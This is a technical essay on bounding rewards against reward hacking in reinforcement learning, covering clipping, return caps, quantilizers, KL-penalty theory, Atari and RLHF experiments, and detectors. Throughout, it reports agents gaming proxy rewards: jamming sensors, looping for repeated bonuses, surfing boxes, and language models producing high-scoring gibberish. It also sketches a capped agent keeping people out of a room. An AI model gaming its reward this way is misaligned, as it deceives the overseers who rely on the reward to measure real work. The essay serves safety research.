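Amodei and colleagues also noted that a cap does not stop their cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing messes. With its eyes shut, the robot gets the same reward as it would in a clean office, so any cap low enough to remove the exploit's reward would also remove the reward for cleaning. They added that designers might need to cap the total reward rather than the reward per step. Their proposal is three sentences long and includes no proof or experiment, but a good deal about when a cap works can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

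### The most a robot can earn

If no step pays more than R_max, the discounted return can be at most:

S = R_max + γR_max + γ²R_max + …

Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so S − γS = R_max, and therefore:

largest possible return = R_max / (1 − γ)

With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 100.

This ceiling applies to honest work and exploits alike. If honest work earns 0.5 per step, for a return of 50, an exploit can at most double that return, but it needs only 51 to be the better choice.

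The limit does force an exploit to last longer before it outscores the intended behavior. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the intended behavior earns 0.5 per step, for a return of 50. An exploit that earns the maximum of 1 for m steps and then ends the episode has a return of 100 × (1 − 0.99^m), which exceeds 50 only if the exploit lasts at least 69 steps. If the intended behavior earned 0.9 per step, the exploit would have to last at least 230 steps. A limit therefore gives more protection when it is only slightly above what the intended behavior earns.

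### A spike, a stuck sensor and a race

Three hypothetical cases show how much the effect of clipping depends on the details. In each, the discount factor is 0.99 and any reward above 1 is clipped to 1.

- Sensor spike: a robot earns 0.5 per step for sorting parcels. At step 20 it can jolt its sensor, which reads 1,000,000 once and ends the episode.
- Stuck sensor: the same robot can jam the sensor, which then reads 1,000,000 at every step from step 20 onwards.
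- Race: reaching the finish at step 50 pays 1,000 and ends the episode. Alternatively, the racer can circle a target for ever and hit it every five steps for 10 points a time.

| Case | Exploit, unclipped | Intended behaviour, unclipped | Exploit, clipped | Intended behaviour, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor spike | 818,000 | 50 | 0.82 | 50 |
| Stuck sensor | 81.8 million | 50 | 82 | 50 |
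| Race | 194 | 605 | 19.4 | 0.6 |

A reward at step 20 is multiplied by 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The table leaves out rewards from earlier steps, where honest work would add at most 9.1 points. Clipping removes the robot's incentive to pursue the spike, because doing so would mean giving up a return of 50 for one of about 10 at best.

If the spike did not end the episode, the robot could collect it and then resume its task. The clipped spike would give a reward of 1 on a step that would otherwise have given 0.5, which adds 0.41 to a return of 50. The exploit would still increase the return, but the gain might be too small for training to ever detect among the ordinary variation between episodes.

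With the stuck sensor, clipping divides the exploit's reward by a million, but the exploit still earns more than the intended behavior. Everitt and colleagues' shower robot has the same problem. They considered assuming that the observed reward is always within some small distance of the true reward, but rejected this because all their examples violate it. Limiting reward to 1 doesn't make the assumption true, because the observed reward can still be 1 when the true reward is 0, an error as large as the entire range.

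In the race, the designers created the exploit when they clipped the reward. Finishing was originally worth three times as much as circling. Clipping reduced the reward for finishing to no more than that for a single target, which made circling worth 32 times as much as finishing. Clipping large penalties can also create an exploit, as with the collision penalties in the driving audit.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is its profit. Most of what matters in trading may come from a few huge gains and losses, but an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to consider their size.

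Finishing the race is worth 0.605 times the limit, so raising the limit above about 321 would make it better than circling. But with a limit of 321, a sensor jam at step 20 is worth around 26,000, far more than the 605 for finishing the race without any limit.

The designers could instead divide every reward by 1,000 and then clip at 1. Finishing would still be worth more than circling (0.605 versus 0.194), but a one-step sensor spike at step 20 would be worth 0.82, more than finishing, because it comes earlier. Clipping seems best suited to tasks with many legitimate rewards of similar size, where one false reading cannot outweigh an episode of work, but it is poorly suited to a race with one large reward.

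### Capping the whole episode

A return cap handles repetition better than clipping does, because a racer that circles forever cannot collect more than the cap. But every policy that reaches the cap earns the same return, so the reward cannot distinguish a good policy from an exploit if both reach it.

In the earlier toy example, walking earned 10 and skidding earned 40. A cap of 10 makes the two rewards equal, so training no longer pushes a robot that already walks to skid instead. But a beginner that earns only 3 gains 7 from its first skid, the same as from its first successful walk. It will probably learn whichever it happens to do more often, and an exploit is often easier than the task. Once it skids reliably, it can't earn more by learning to walk.

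Even the tie may not be exact. Suppose a trained walker reaches the cap of 10 in 95% of episodes and earns 6 when it stumbles, for an average of 9.8. A skid that works every time averages 10, so the reward still favors it, though the cap has cut its advantage from about 30 points to 0.2. A jammed sensor could be especially rewarding here because it gives the same reading every time.

A cap can also lead an agent to put too much effort into making sure it has succeeded. Suppose a robot earns at most 1 point for leaving a cup on a table, and succeeds 99% of the time. A check that raises this to 99.9% adds 0.009 points to its average return, and another that raises it to 99.99% adds 0.0009. If checking doesn't reduce its reward, an agent that maximises its average return has no reason to stop. It might guard the cup all day, or keep people out of the room in case they knock it over.

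A penalty of 0.001 per check would make the second check worthwhile but not the third, though the designers would have to choose its size sensibly. This worry applies mainly to agents that plan well. A simple policy gradient learner probably couldn't detect a gain of 0.0009 in the noise of training.

A cap on total return can stop penalties from having any effect. A robot that has collected 500 points under a cap of 100 can have 40 collisions, each with a 10-point penalty, before its capped return falls. Designers can avoid this by capping only the positive rewards and subtracting the penalties afterwards.

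Designers also have to choose the cap. A cap of 10 would leave the walker no reason to learn the skilled gait worth 60, while a cap of 60 would not reduce the 40 points it gets for skidding. To choose well, designers need a fair idea of what good performance earns, which they may not have for a new task.

### Choosing at random among good behaviours

A return cap doesn't determine which of the tied policies the robot ends up with, but quantilizing, which Everitt and colleagues applied to corrupt rewards, does. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method for an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the designer supplies a base distribution of behaviours, such as the ways people would drive the robot. The quantilizer ranks these by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

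With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top-scoring tenth of that distribution. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring behaviour the base distribution can produce.

This method gives a guarantee that a reward limit does not. Choosing only from the top fraction q can make any behaviour at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. If every behaviour has some hidden cost, which may be zero but cannot be negative, then:

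expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost of the base distribution

The designers don't have to know what the hidden cost is, so the guarantee covers exploits that nobody foresaw. According to MIRI, quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit cost in this way.

Suppose people drive the walker, and once in 1,000 runs it falls into a skid that does 100 points of damage. The proxy doesn't measure the damage and scores the skid highest.

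| Fraction q | Chance of a skid | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 100 |

A smaller q earns more proxy reward, so a designer who watches only the proxy sees an improvement in every row. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q will seem to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also asks where a trusted base distribution comes from, and how anyone would estimate that distribution's expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk.

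A quantilizer also limits originality, because it never does anything that its base distribution would never do. If people would produce an excellent new gait once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about 1/10,000 to use that gait reliably. The guarantee then allows a hidden cost up to 10,000 times that of the base distribution. Anomaly detectors involve the same tradeoff between blocking exploits and allowing discoveries.

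The robot also has to quantilize over whole episodes. If it quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1, a particular pair of actions can become 100 times as likely, and a particular sequence of ten actions ten billion times as likely. A walker takes 1,000 steps in an episode, so the guarantee would soon be useless. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* adapts the idea to choosing a policy for a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards.

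### When the quantilizer's guarantee fails

Requiring hidden costs to be non-negative is more restrictive than it looks. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the proxy reward and a hidden part that can be good or bad. The demonstrations are adequate if the hidden part is acceptable on average.

Suppose half the demonstrations have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half have hidden damage of 100. The average hidden effect is zero, so the demonstrators look safe. If the proxy ranks the damaging half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses a damaging behaviour every time, because it discards the half whose benefits offset the damage in the average.

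Carey proves that the quantilizer gives the best guarantee when hidden benefits have an upper limit. If hidden benefits and hidden damage are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If only the damage is limited, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer in between. A bounded proxy reward limits what the agent can gain on the proxy. It doesn't establish any of these conditions, and the damage to the real task may still be of any size.

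Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, training them on human demonstrations:

- In *Mountain Car*, a car has to climb out of a valley to a finishing line. The proxy rewarded it for being far to the right, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent sat on the right-hand hill without finishing.
- In *Hopper*, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. The proxy rewarded leaning forward, and the ordinary agent leaned until it fell over.
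- In *Video Pinball*, the proxy was the game's score. The ordinary agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

The quantilizers beat the ordinary agents on true performance in all three tasks. In *Hopper*, the quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations also did much better than plain imitation, but those with a larger q did not. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

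Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which overstates the result if imitation counts as a baseline. Quantilization worked best in *Hopper*, although the theory predicted it would work best in *Video Pinball*, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. Carey points out that the trained networks only approximate a true quantilizer and learn from just a sample of the base distribution.

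These results suggest that imitation is a strong alternative to quantilizing when good demonstrations exist. It also avoided the exploits, and it needs no proxy reward. Quantilizing is worth the extra effort only if the best demonstrations are noticeably better than the average one and the proxy reward can distinguish them.

Unlike clipping, which limits the reward values, a quantilizer limits how hard the agent optimises them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, defend a related approach, which is to limit the agent's capability. They prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes brings about a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. They accept that most recorded cases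 of reward hacking have been benign, as the boat and Lego block cases were.

### When errors are rare but enormous

Another way to limit optimisation is to penalise a policy for moving away from a trusted one. Kwa and colleagues asked when such a penalty is enough, and their answer gives the clearest theoretical case for bounding a reward. They wrote about language models, which developers often train this way, but the central mathematics concerns probability and applies more widely. Some policy gradient algorithms used in robotics also penalise or limit large policy changes.

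They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of the behaviour and X is the error. They measure the distance between the new policy P and the trusted policy Q by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence = sum over outcomes of P(outcome) × log(P(outcome) / Q(outcome))

It is zero when the policies behave identically, and grows as the new policy favours outcomes that were rare under the trusted one.

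The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error has a light tail if its chance of exceeding a value t falls at least exponentially as t grows. It has a heavy tail if that chance falls more slowly than any exponential, which leaves a small but non-negligible chance of an extremely large error.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the return under the trusted policy has a heavy tail and a finite average, a distribution close to the original can have an average as high as one likes. They construct it by choosing a huge value t and raising the chance that the return exceeds t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. As t grows, such returns become rarer under the new distribution, and its KL divergence from the original shrinks towards zero.

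The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e⁻ᵗ. In each row, the average error rises by at least 10.

| Error exceeds | New chance of this | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the policy incurs about the same penalty however large an error it exploits. With the heavy tail, it can keep almost all its ordinary behaviour and exploit an enormous error once in 10,000 episodes. Its average proxy reward can then be arbitrarily high while its true performance is no better than the trusted policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

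The paper extends the result to policies by assuming that an action in a given state always has the same effect and that the return depends only on the final state. Text generation fits these assumptions because the final state is the whole text. A simulator without random noise could fit if its state included a running total of reward, but a real robot with slipping feet would not fit exactly. The paper doesn't claim that training will find these policies, and considers it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence would both grow.

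Heavy-tailed errors are a problem for quantilizers too. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random from all outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which amounts to quantilizing. If the true value V and the error X are independent and X has a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to the base average, because the highest scores then come almost entirely from large errors.

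### What a bound fixes, and what it leaves

Kwa and colleagues state that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. With a per-step limit of 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100. A policy must then produce a maximum error in roughly one episode in ten to raise its average return by about 10. For the heavy-tailed error in the table, this requires a KL divergence of about 1.06, more than 400 times the divergence needed to exploit an error of 100,000.

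The exploit also becomes much easier to notice. Someone who watches 50 episodes has a 99.5% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in one episode in ten, but only a 0.5% chance if it occurs in one in 10,000. Limiting rewards helps human inspection even when it doesn't stop the exploit, which seems an underrated benefit.

The size of the bound matters, since every number a computer stores is bounded in some sense. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a reward over finitely many outcomes cannot have a heavy tail in the strict mathematical sense, but can behave as if it did when its values are large enough. A limit of 1,000,000 would be of little use for the parcel-sorting robot.

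The designers also have to apply the limit to each episode's return before averaging over episodes. If they instead flatten the average return, so that raising it beyond a certain point brings almost no further benefit, a policy can still reach that point through a few very large errors in the reward. It then does best by staying as close as possible to the trusted policy. Kwa and colleagues conclude that all near-optimal policies under such a scheme are only about as good as the trusted policy.

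A bound on reward doesn't help with errors that depend on behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty makes the true value V grow without limit if V is unbounded, V is independent of the error X, and both have light tails. The result can fail without independence. In one of their counterexamples, V follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the proxy makes errors only when V is within one standard deviation of zero. Those errors average zero, have light tails and are twice as spread out as V. The highest scores therefore go to mediocre behaviour with a large positive error, and the expected true value falls back to zero.

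Robot exploits usually rely on an error that may be modest but that the robot can produce at any time. The gripper in front of the camera gets a false reward because of its position, and the stuck sensor gives a false reading because the robot jammed it.

Some evidence from language models suggests that dependence between error and true value causes problems even without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two learned reward models gave to thousands of random or generated texts, and found them broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but the best one was a very poor exploit. Using it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised average reward by only roughly 0.02. Yet Gao and colleagues (2023) had found that optimising small reward models too hard lowered true performance. Kwa and colleagues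 think dependence explains this, though they allow for other explanations.

Rewards may be more prone to heavy tails in simulated robots than in language models, because a number overflow or a bad collision can produce an absurdly large reward in a single step. Researchers could check this with little compute by running a trusted policy with random disturbances for a few million steps and measuring how quickly rewards become rarer as they get larger. A heavy tail would be a good reason to clip rewards, provided the largest legitimate rewards were well below the limit.

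## Experiments with clipped, saturating and binary rewards

Researchers have trained agents on limited rewards since at least 2013, mostly to handle differences in scoring between games rather than to prevent exploits. Atari 2600 games, a standard test for learning agents, have very different scoring scales. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) lists top scores ranging from 10 in *Surround* to 89 million in *Video Pinball*. Larger rewards cause larger changes to a neural network's weights, so a learning rate that suits one game can ruin training on another.

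*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1, which allowed the same learning rate to work for all seven games in the study. In their better-known 2015 paper, Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, which has the same effect because Atari scores are whole numbers.

The researchers clipped rewards only during training and judged their agents by the game's real score. This makes Atari unusually convenient for studying reward limits, because the proxy (the clipped reward) and the intended objective (the game's score) are both easy to measure.

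According to the 2013 paper, an agent trained on clipped rewards can't distinguish large rewards from small ones. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points and eating a pellet earns 25, but clipping makes both worth 1.

### Atari without clipping

Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, replaced clipping with a method called PopArt. Their agent learns by predicting returns, and PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values it is trying to predict, known as targets. The network then learns from:

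normalised target = (target − μ) / σ

Whenever μ or σ changes, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer to keep its predictions in the original units the same. A ghost worth 1,600 points therefore still counts 64 times as much as a pellet.

PopArt also limits the damage from a sudden spike, because no normalised target can be further from zero than √((1 − β)/β), where β is the weight of each new target in the running averages. With β = 0.0001, the limit is about 100. A false sensor reading of 1,000,000 is then much less likely to wreck the network in one update, but the agent can still learn that causing this reading is worth 1,000,000, so the incentive to exploit the sensor remains.

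Van Hasselt and colleagues compared PopArt with reward clipping on 57 games. The PopArt agent scored at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of them. Its scores were much higher in some games, such as *Centipede*, and much lower in others, such as *Video Pinball*. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts, which clipping had made worth no more than pellets.

The true rewards didn't always produce better play. In *Time Pilot*, the PopArt agent quickly shot a mothership to reach the next level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attributed this partly to discounting, because both agents optimized only for rewards in the next dozen or so seconds.

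Clipping changes the agent's objective and also makes training more stable, so a simple comparison can't show which effect matters. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) partly separates the two effects. It trained single agents to play all 57 games, with and without each method. The table gives the median score, where 100% is human performance.

| Agent | With clipping | Without clipping |
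|---|---|---|
| Without PopArt | Barely 60% | Close to 0% |
| With PopArt | 110% | 101% |

Clipping added almost 60 percentage points for the agent that had no other way to handle different reward scales, but only 9 for the agent with PopArt. Most of clipping's benefit in Atari therefore seems to come from stable training.

The remaining benefit may be specific to these games. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), collecting many rewards of any size happens to suit the design of many Atari games. That strategy would suit a warehouse robot much less, because one serious collision can matter more than a thousand smooth deliveries.

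### Bowling without strikes

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained agents on 61 games with clipped rewards. In *Bowling*, ten strikes in a row earn a single reward of 300 points, which clipping reduces to 1. Their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares because knocking the pins down one at a time earned more separate rewards. Clipping created this exploit, much as it made circling more valuable than finishing in the hypothetical race.

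They also found agents stuck in loops. In *Bank Heist*, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, so the agent collected the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. Similar loops appeared in *Elevator Action*, *Kangaroo*, *Krull* and *Tutankham*.

Toromanoff and colleagues list these loops separately and don't attribute them to clipping. Clipping may have contributed, since an agent that can't tell that progress earns a larger reward has less incentive to leave a loop. They make a similar point about *Kangaroo*, where the agent never tried to reach the second level. But loops can also arise without clipping, as with the boat that circled the lagoon. Retraining the same agents on unclipped rewards would test whether clipping contributed.

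At least five of the 61 games, or about 8%, therefore produced a loop even though no step could earn more than 1 point. This is one of the few figures for how often a particular kind of exploit occurred across a known set of tasks, but the researchers trained on most of the games only once.

Clipping probably helped in one case from the same study. When the score in *Asterix* reaches one million, the emulator resets it to zero and sends the agent a reward of −1,000,000. Clipping turns this false penalty into −1. The agent kept playing almost perfectly, although its recorded score kept resetting to zero. An agent trained on the raw reward might have learned to stop scoring just short of a million. A reward limit should handle rare, enormous errors like this one well, though this error was a false penalty rather than a false bonus.

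### Exploits in physical tasks with limited rewards

Several of the exploits in simulated bodies also occurred under limited rewards. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gave hide-and-seek players only 1 or −1 per step, plus a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the play area. An episode had 240 steps, and the first 40% earned nothing while the hiders prepared, so a seeker could earn at most 144 points.

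After about 380 million episodes, the seekers still learned to surf on boxes. Surfing into a shelter earns a seeker the same 1 point per step as walking through an open door, so surfing earned no extra reward that a lower limit could have removed.

The variety of the environment affected whether surfing appeared. Baker and colleagues counted six stages of strategy, with surfing as the fifth. All six appeared in versions with random walls, but only two to four appeared in versions without walls. The more varied environments seem to have helped the agents discover this exploit, although varying a simulation can weaken some others.

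The Lego case is less clear-cut. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) normally gave the arm a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The arm flipped the block under a different reward, which depended on the height of the block's bottom face. This reward also had a practical limit, because a block that the arm has let go of can't rest much higher than whatever is under it.

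| Exploit | Reward during training | Would a lower limit per step have removed the incentive? |
|---|---|---|
| Surfing on boxes in hide-and-seek | 1 or −1 per step, −10 for leaving | No, surfing earned the same as ordinary seeking |
| Flipping the Lego block | Limited in practice by the block's height | No, a stacked block earned the same |
| Drinking forever in Hungry Thirsty (calculated, not observed) | −1 to 1 per step | No, the ranking of the four situations was wrong |
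| Avoiding strikes in *Bowling* | Clipped to −1 to 1 | No, the limit caused the exploit |
| Loops in *Bank Heist* and four other games | Clipped to −1 to 1 | Probably not, because the agent could repeat a small reward |

The DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulated bodies, is designed so that every reward lies between 0 and 1, except in one group of tasks (*dm_control*, 2020). *Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the formula for the running cheetah, whose reward stops rising at a speed of 10. Cartwheeling faster than that would therefore earn no more than running at 10. The cheetah could still learn to cartwheel if that were the easiest way to reach 10.

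The suite's walker earns the full reward when its torso is above 1.2 metres and it moves forward at 1 metre per second or more. The formula multiplies a score for height by a score for speed, so a robot that slides flat on the floor earns little or nothing. Because the speed score is capped, skidding faster than 1 metre per second earns nothing more, but a robot that skids upright at that speed still earns as much as one that walks.

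### Why these cases can't measure the effect

The cases in the table show that agents can find exploits when rewards are limited, but not whether limits make exploits rarer, because nobody trained a second group of seekers on an unlimited version of the same reward.

Designers tend to choose a reward of 0 or 1 for tasks where success is easy to check, and these tasks may have fewer exploits whatever the reward's range. Comparing projects that used limited rewards with projects that didn't would therefore not show whether the limits prevented exploits.

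The Atari comparisons have control groups, but they recorded scores and didn't count exploits. A median score can hide a game in which the agent found a reward loop. It also provides no information about a task whose official score is itself a poor measure of performance, such as the boat race.

### A controlled test on language models

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a much more direct test in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, though with language models. They trained a small language model, Gemma2-2B, to earn high scores from a reward model, which had learned from pairs of answers much as the simulated gripper's reward predictor learned from pairs of clips. They used PPO, a policy gradient method that robotics researchers also use.

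To measure true performance, they used a separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare each new answer with one from the model before this training. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. When they trained on the raw reward, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell. One answer, to a request for help with presentation slides, was a meaningless string of technical and aerospace terms.

The researchers then capped the reward at different fixed values. With a cap of 5, for example, any score above 5 counts as 5. Lower caps reduced reward hacking and improved the win rate. This is close to an ideal test of a reward limit, because only the cap changed.

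They also compared several ways of transforming the reward. The method they recommend, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference answer and passes the result through an S-shaped curve:

training reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − reference score))

This gives 0.5 when the answer scores the same as the reference and approaches 1 as it scores higher. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public set of test questions, after one pass through the training data. The rates are corrected for length because judges tend to favour long answers.

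| Treatment of the reward | Limits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.10% |
| Subtract the running mean and divide by the running standard deviation | None | 0.03% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | Moving | 0.00% |
| Logarithm of an S-shaped curve | Upper limit only | 47.56% |
| Rescale using the lowest and highest scores so far | 0 and 1 | 66.98% |
| PAR | 0 and 1 | 70.81% |

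Clipping failed completely, probably because the limits were tied to the running mean. As the model learned to earn higher scores, the mean and the permitted range rose together, so the ceiling never held the reward down for long. An engineer who sets a robot's reward limit from recent returns could make the same mistake.

The two methods with fixed limits at both ends did best, but a fixed range was not enough by itself. Fu and colleagues also tried an S-shaped curve with the same limits as PAR that stayed flat for longer and then rose abruptly. With this curve, the model learned more slowly at first and later showed reward hacking. Averaging the weights of five reward models, without limiting the reward, also worked, giving a win rate of 60.67%.

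### Delayed or prevented

Fu and colleagues then trained models with the three best methods for a second pass through the data. The win rates of the rescaling and averaging methods fell, while PAR's stayed high. They conclude that PAR "delays the onset of reward hacking". Claiming only a delay fits the evidence, because two passes are too few to tell whether PAR's win rate would stay high after ten.

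Under this formula, a delay is more plausible than prevention because the incentive to exploit the reward model weakens as scores rise but never disappears. Raising an answer's score from the reference level to one point above it increases the training reward from 0.50 to 0.73. Raising it from four points above the reference level to five increases the reward from 0.982 to 0.993, about one-twentieth of the first gain.

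A hard ceiling does remove the incentive above a certain score, though not for exploits that already pay below it.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a larger model, Llama3.1-8B, with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. With the raw reward, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% as the reward kept rising. PAR reduced this drop but did not prevent it, and the win rate ended near 62%.

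GRPO's normalisation may be part of the reason. It subtracts the average reward of a group of answers and divides by their standard deviation. In a group of two answers, rewards of 0.982 and 0.993 therefore produce the same learning signal as rewards of 0.50 and 0.73, so the division largely undoes the flattening. Many training algorithms normalise their learning signal in some way, so engineers should check whether theirs does before relying on a saturating reward.

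Fu and colleagues offer a different explanation. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict returns, and very large rewards make those predictions unstable. GRPO has no critic, so limiting rewards helps it less. This fits the Atari results, where clipping also helped mainly by keeping training stable.

They also acknowledge that PAR did little to improve the best win rate reached during training. A researcher who stopped training on the raw reward at the right moment would have done nearly as well. PAR's main benefit is a longer period in which stopping gives a good result, which is useful because in practice nobody knows exactly when to stop.

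### Whether the result applies to robots

The part of the benefit that comes from a stable critic probably carries over to robots. Robots trained with PPO also have critics, and a physics glitch can produce a far larger reward spike than any reward model can.

The effect on exploits is harder to transfer to robots. A language model in this experiment receives the reward model's score once, at the end of its answer, so limiting that score is almost the same as capping the return. A robot usually receives a reward at every step and can repeat a small exploit hundreds of times.

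The errors also occur at different reward levels. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preference scores matched the judge's fairly well up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that. Flattening the top of the reward curve therefore weakened the incentive where the reward was least reliable. The flipped Lego block, by contrast, earned an ordinary score, in a range that designers can't flatten without weakening the reward for real stacking.

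PAR also needs a reference answer, which it gets from a model that can already answer questions. A walker that starts with random torques has no such reference. Engineers with a trusted controller could use its return as the reference.

None of these studies trained the same robot with and without a reward limit and counted the exploits. Such an experiment would need fairly few resources in simulation. Researchers could give a walker a sensor it can jam, hide its true speed from it, and train it with clipping, PopArt, both and neither, as in the Atari table. This would separate clipping's effect on incentives from its effect on stability.

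An experiment comparing limited and unlimited rewards would need more training runs than usual. Baker and colleagues, for example, plotted their main hide-and-seek results from three runs. If half the runs with unlimited rewards ended in an exploit, compared with a quarter of those with a limit, researchers would need about 58 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

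### What limits cost the learner

The most obvious drawback of clipping is that it removes the difference between large and small rewards. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that two rewards can look the same after clipping even when they result from very different situations. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) names clipping as one reason many agents don't directly optimise the objective that researchers judge them on.

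Dividing all rewards by a large number keeps their proportions, but it can stop the agent from learning. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested different reward scales on a small game called *Catch* with A2C, another algorithm that uses a critic. The agent scored 0.993 with normal rewards, 0.002 with rewards 1,000 times larger and 0.008 with rewards 1,000 times smaller. PopArt raised the score to 0.996 with the large rewards but didn't help with the small ones. The best policy is the same at all three scales, so the failures came from the learning process.

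A reward that levels off also gives the agent little guidance wherever the curve is flat. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) deliberately made the Control Suite's walker task harder in this way by replacing every reward below a chosen threshold with zero. The robot therefore earned nothing for small improvements early in training. Raising the threshold made it harder for the robot to find behaviour that earned any reward.

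Popov and colleagues trained an arm to stack Lego bricks. On the two simpler tasks, the arm earned a binary reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the original version of their algorithm had made no visible progress towards stacking after a million steps. When they updated the networks 40 times per step instead of once, the first successful policies appeared after a few hundred thousand steps. For the full task, they also designed intermediate rewards and started some episodes partway through.

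The height reward that led the arm to flip the block appears to have been one of these intermediate rewards. A reward given only when the blocks were stacked would not have rewarded the flip, but the arm would also have earned nothing for all its early attempts.

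## Experiments on flagging unusual returns and behaviour

A detector does not change the reward, so it avoids the drawbacks of clipping. It only has to flag suspicious episodes or policies, which it can do by monitoring the return, the reward signal or the behaviour.

The reward signal, the sequence of rewards within an episode, can show differences that the return does not. Two episodes can both earn 1,000, one through a steady point per step and the other through a single jump when a sensor jams. Comparing the robot's actions with a trusted policy's could reveal a skid even if it earns exactly as much as walking.

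### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how exploits appear as agents become more capable, and then tested several behaviour detectors on the results. They used four simulations:

- a road network where the agent drives one or more cars among simulated human drivers
- a COVID outbreak where the agent tightens, loosens or keeps the social distancing rules each day
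- *Riverraid*, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river
- a patient with type 1 diabetes, to whom the agent gives insulin

None of these involves a walking or grasping robot, but driving is at least a physical task.

For each simulation, Pan and colleagues wrote a reward that represented the intended objective and at least one faulty proxy for it, making nine proxies in total. Some proxies gave the right quantities the wrong weights. Others replaced one quantity with another, such as commute time with average speed, or measured the right quantity in only part of the system. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the intended reward. They repeated this with neural networks of different sizes, the largest having between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

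| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Did the intended return fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
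| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The intended return fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the agents' behaviour changed abruptly above a certain network size. The researchers designed the faults themselves, so five in nine doesn't show how often ordinary rewards go wrong.

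The count also omits some problems. On *Riverraid*, longer training under the proxy that underweights smooth movement eventually lowered the intended return, though a bigger network did not. Under the proxy that penalises shooting, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. They earned a high reward for surviving without firing.

Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of objective. In the COVID simulation, the larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules are unpopular when few people are visibly ill, though many public health officials might call it good policy.

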